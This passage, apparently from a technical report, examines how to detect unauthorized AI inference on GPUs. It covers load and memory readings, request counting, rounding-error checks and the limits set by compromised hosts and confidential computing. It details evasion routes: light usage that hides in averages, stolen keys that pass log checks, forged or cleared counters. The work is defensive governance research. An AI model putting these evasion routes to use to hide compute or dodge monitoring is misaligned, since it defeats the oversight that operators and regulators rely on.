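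The load reading from nvidia-smi is crude but useful here. It can show 100% when only a single multiprocessor is working, so it is very sensitive to any work on an idle GPU.

Light use is easier to miss. Suppose an intruder runs the eight-billion-parameter model from the previous section and asks it 20 questions a day, each of which takes about four seconds to answer. The GPU is then busy for about 80 seconds a day, or 0.1% of the time, which would be too little to notice in a daily average. Memory use is a better clue, because the model's 16 GB of weights stay in the GPU's memory between questions unless the intruder unloads them each time.

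False alarms will mostly come from people who forgot to book the machine, or from maintenance programs that test the hardware. Asking the machine's owner usually resolves them.

### A rendering server that starts inference

A rendering server is often busy, so the monitor can't rely on load and has to recognize the type of work. Rendering usually makes little use of the tensor units, so an unfamiliar process that keeps them active for an hour should stand out.

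The baseline for rendering has to cover a wide enough range of scenes and allow for renderers that clean up their images with neural networks. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when a GPU declared for inference did non-AI work instead. This is encouraging, but detecting inference on a server declared for rendering is the opposite case, and rendering varies more than the decode and idling that Kimpson used. Rahman and Tajdari recorded both rendering and inference but gave no separate score for telling them apart.

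Cloud providers could handle this case by asking customers what they intend to run. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that providers collect these declarations for large workloads, check them with an automatic classifier, and investigate when the classifier's result is uncertain. They cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads, but warn that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each alarm led to a report to a regulator. They also expect real workloads to vary more than those used in the tests.

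An alarm would show that the server is doing something other than rendering, but the work could still be authorized. For example, an artist might be trying out an image generator with the manager's approval. On a server with one declared purpose, such exceptions should be rare enough for someone to check each one.

### Extra requests on a permitted server

The hardest case is a server that already runs a permitted language model and also receives unauthorized requests. The process, account, weights and type of work are all legitimate, so the only change is a very small increase in the amount of work.

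The following figures use the same model and GPU as before, with 2,000 tokens of conversation per request:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second | Arithmetic capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.05 ms | 884 | 4.5% |
| 9 | 9.18 ms | 980 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 16.39 ms | 3,900 | 20.0% |
| 65 | 16.52 ms | 3,930 | 20.2% |

Memory traffic is at its limit in every row. On the busier server, one unauthorized request raises the use of arithmetic capacity by less than 0.2 percentage points and slows the other requests by 0.8%. If the number of legitimate requests varies between 40 and 80 during the day, no baseline could reveal the unauthorized one. Kimpson didn't test this case.

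The operator has to count requests instead. Companies that sell access to a model by the token already do this for billing, but how much the count helps detect an intruder depends on how the intruder gets in. If the intruder uses a stolen password or access key, the requests appear in the log under a real customer's name. No requests are missing from the count, so the only clue may be a change in that customer's usage or bill.

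An intruder on the server could bypass the log, and the GPU would then do more work than the log records. To detect an extra 3 million tokens on a day when the log records 300 million, the operator would have to predict the GPU's workload from the log to within 1%. That is difficult because the work per token depends on prompt lengths and batch sizes. Kimpson notes that estimates of hidden computation from power draw become much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work.

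Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found a more precise check based on rounding errors. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The software that runs a language model chooses the order of additions partly based on how many requests are in the batch. The answer to a legitimate request can therefore contain a tiny numerical trace of how many other requests the GPU was processing at the same time.

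To use this, the server logs the batch size, a single whole number, at every step. An inspector later picks some of the logged requests, repeats the calculation with the stated batch size, and compares the results with the originals bit by bit. If the server included an unreported request in the batch, the results may not match. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs under fixed conditions, except with certain software for compressed models. The inspector doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor.

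The check can miss an extra request, because neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and in prefill the batch size stopped affecting the result for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the result, so the trace can reveal an extra request but not what was in it. A request sent with a stolen key would also pass, because the server would log it like any other.

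### Who can see the readings?

A machine's owner can see its hardware counters, processes and job list. A cloud provider sees less of what its customers do. According to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers, these companies already record the hardware each customer rents, the hours of use, the power consumption and the network traffic between machines. Some also record GPU load and memory traffic. By design, providers typically can't inspect the customer's code or data.

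Each provider also sees only its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names this as the main limitation of providers' records, which leave out computers on a company's own premises and can't be used to track a customer across providers.

A chip maker normally receives no readings from its chips after selling them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an exception, because customers can choose to install software that, according to Nvidia, sends readings from each machine to a service Nvidia runs. When it announced the project, Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. An intruder probably wouldn't enroll their own GPUs, but a victim's GPUs might be enrolled. Even then, the readings would lack the user and job information needed to establish whether the use was authorized.

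### If the host is compromised

Monfared and colleagues say that an intruder who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log of its use. Process records are also vulnerable. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi lists one command that turns process accounting off and another that clears the records.

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud customer, who controls only the programs on a rented machine, and the hardware's operator, who controls all of its software. A cloud provider can still trust its own readings when it monitors a customer, but an intruder who takes over the host has the same control as the operator. Rahman and Tajdari say that trustworthy readings then require a path from the GPU that the host can't tamper with, a signature from a key built into the hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the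 monitoring software. The signature also has to prevent an intruder from replaying earlier readings from authorized work.

Current products provide only part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Fleet Intelligence can check a GPU's firmware and configuration against signed reference values, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not which job the GPU is running or for whom.

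A current probe like the ones that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used doesn't rely on the host's software, so its readings are the hardest to forge. They are also the hardest to link to a person, because they don't include user names.

Keeping the list of permitted jobs on a separate, well-protected server would restore part of that link. If the probe shows heavy activity at 3 a.m. and the list has no job for that GPU then, the alarm doesn't depend on anything the compromised host reports. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a similar separation for checking a model's outputs, so that an attacker has to break into two systems instead of one. The checking server can be slow and run simple code, which makes it easier to protect.

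### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing encrypts a workload's memory, which already prevents Google Cloud from scanning that memory for miners. It also blocks the provider from seeing some hardware readings.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. Servers also contain a small management computer with its own network connection, which technicians normally use to read temperatures and counters. In confidential mode, they can use it to read only anonymous information about the GPU's health.

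| Information | Ordinary cloud machine | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours of use | Available | Available |
| Power measured outside the machine | Available | Available |
| GPU performance counters | Some providers collect them | Disabled |
| Code and data | Off limits by policy | Encrypted |

The provider could still notice that a supposedly idle machine was drawing a lot of power. It would find it much harder to distinguish rendering from inference, and it couldn't count the requests to a model unless the customer supplied the log.

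Processor makers face the same trade-off. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues) reports that Intel restricts the host's access to counters for protected workloads, which makes anomalies harder to detect. AMD leaves the counters visible, and they leak information about the workload. The paper proposes a defence meant to reduce the leak while keeping the counters useful.

Confidential computing could also help a monitor if customers used it to prove what they were running. The hardware can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, and a provider could require one before a job starts. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

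### The privacy objection

Monitoring customers' workloads can expose trade secrets and personal information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that naive approaches are "potentially disastrous", with serious risks to privacy and human rights. Ansari considers the problem more serious for inference than for training, because monitoring individual queries means monitoring what people ask.

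Rahman and Tajdari reply that coarse readings contain no content, since their classifier has no access to the model's weights, data or code. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from one power reading a second, but such readings can still reveal other information. The Energon attack identified families of language models from power and temperature, and usage times alone could show when an employee works or when a company is preparing to launch a product.

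The reply is strongest for an idle GPU, where a monitor needs only a coarse reading and a booking list. Recognizing inference on a rendering server takes more detailed counters, and probably process names and user accounts, which, unlike a temperature, are personal data. Detecting extra requests on a permitted server requires a log of how many requests each user sent. The log can leave out the text of the requests, but Cankaya's check requires it because an inspector has to know the prompt to repeat the calculation. As an alternative to repeating it, Cankaya mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its input.
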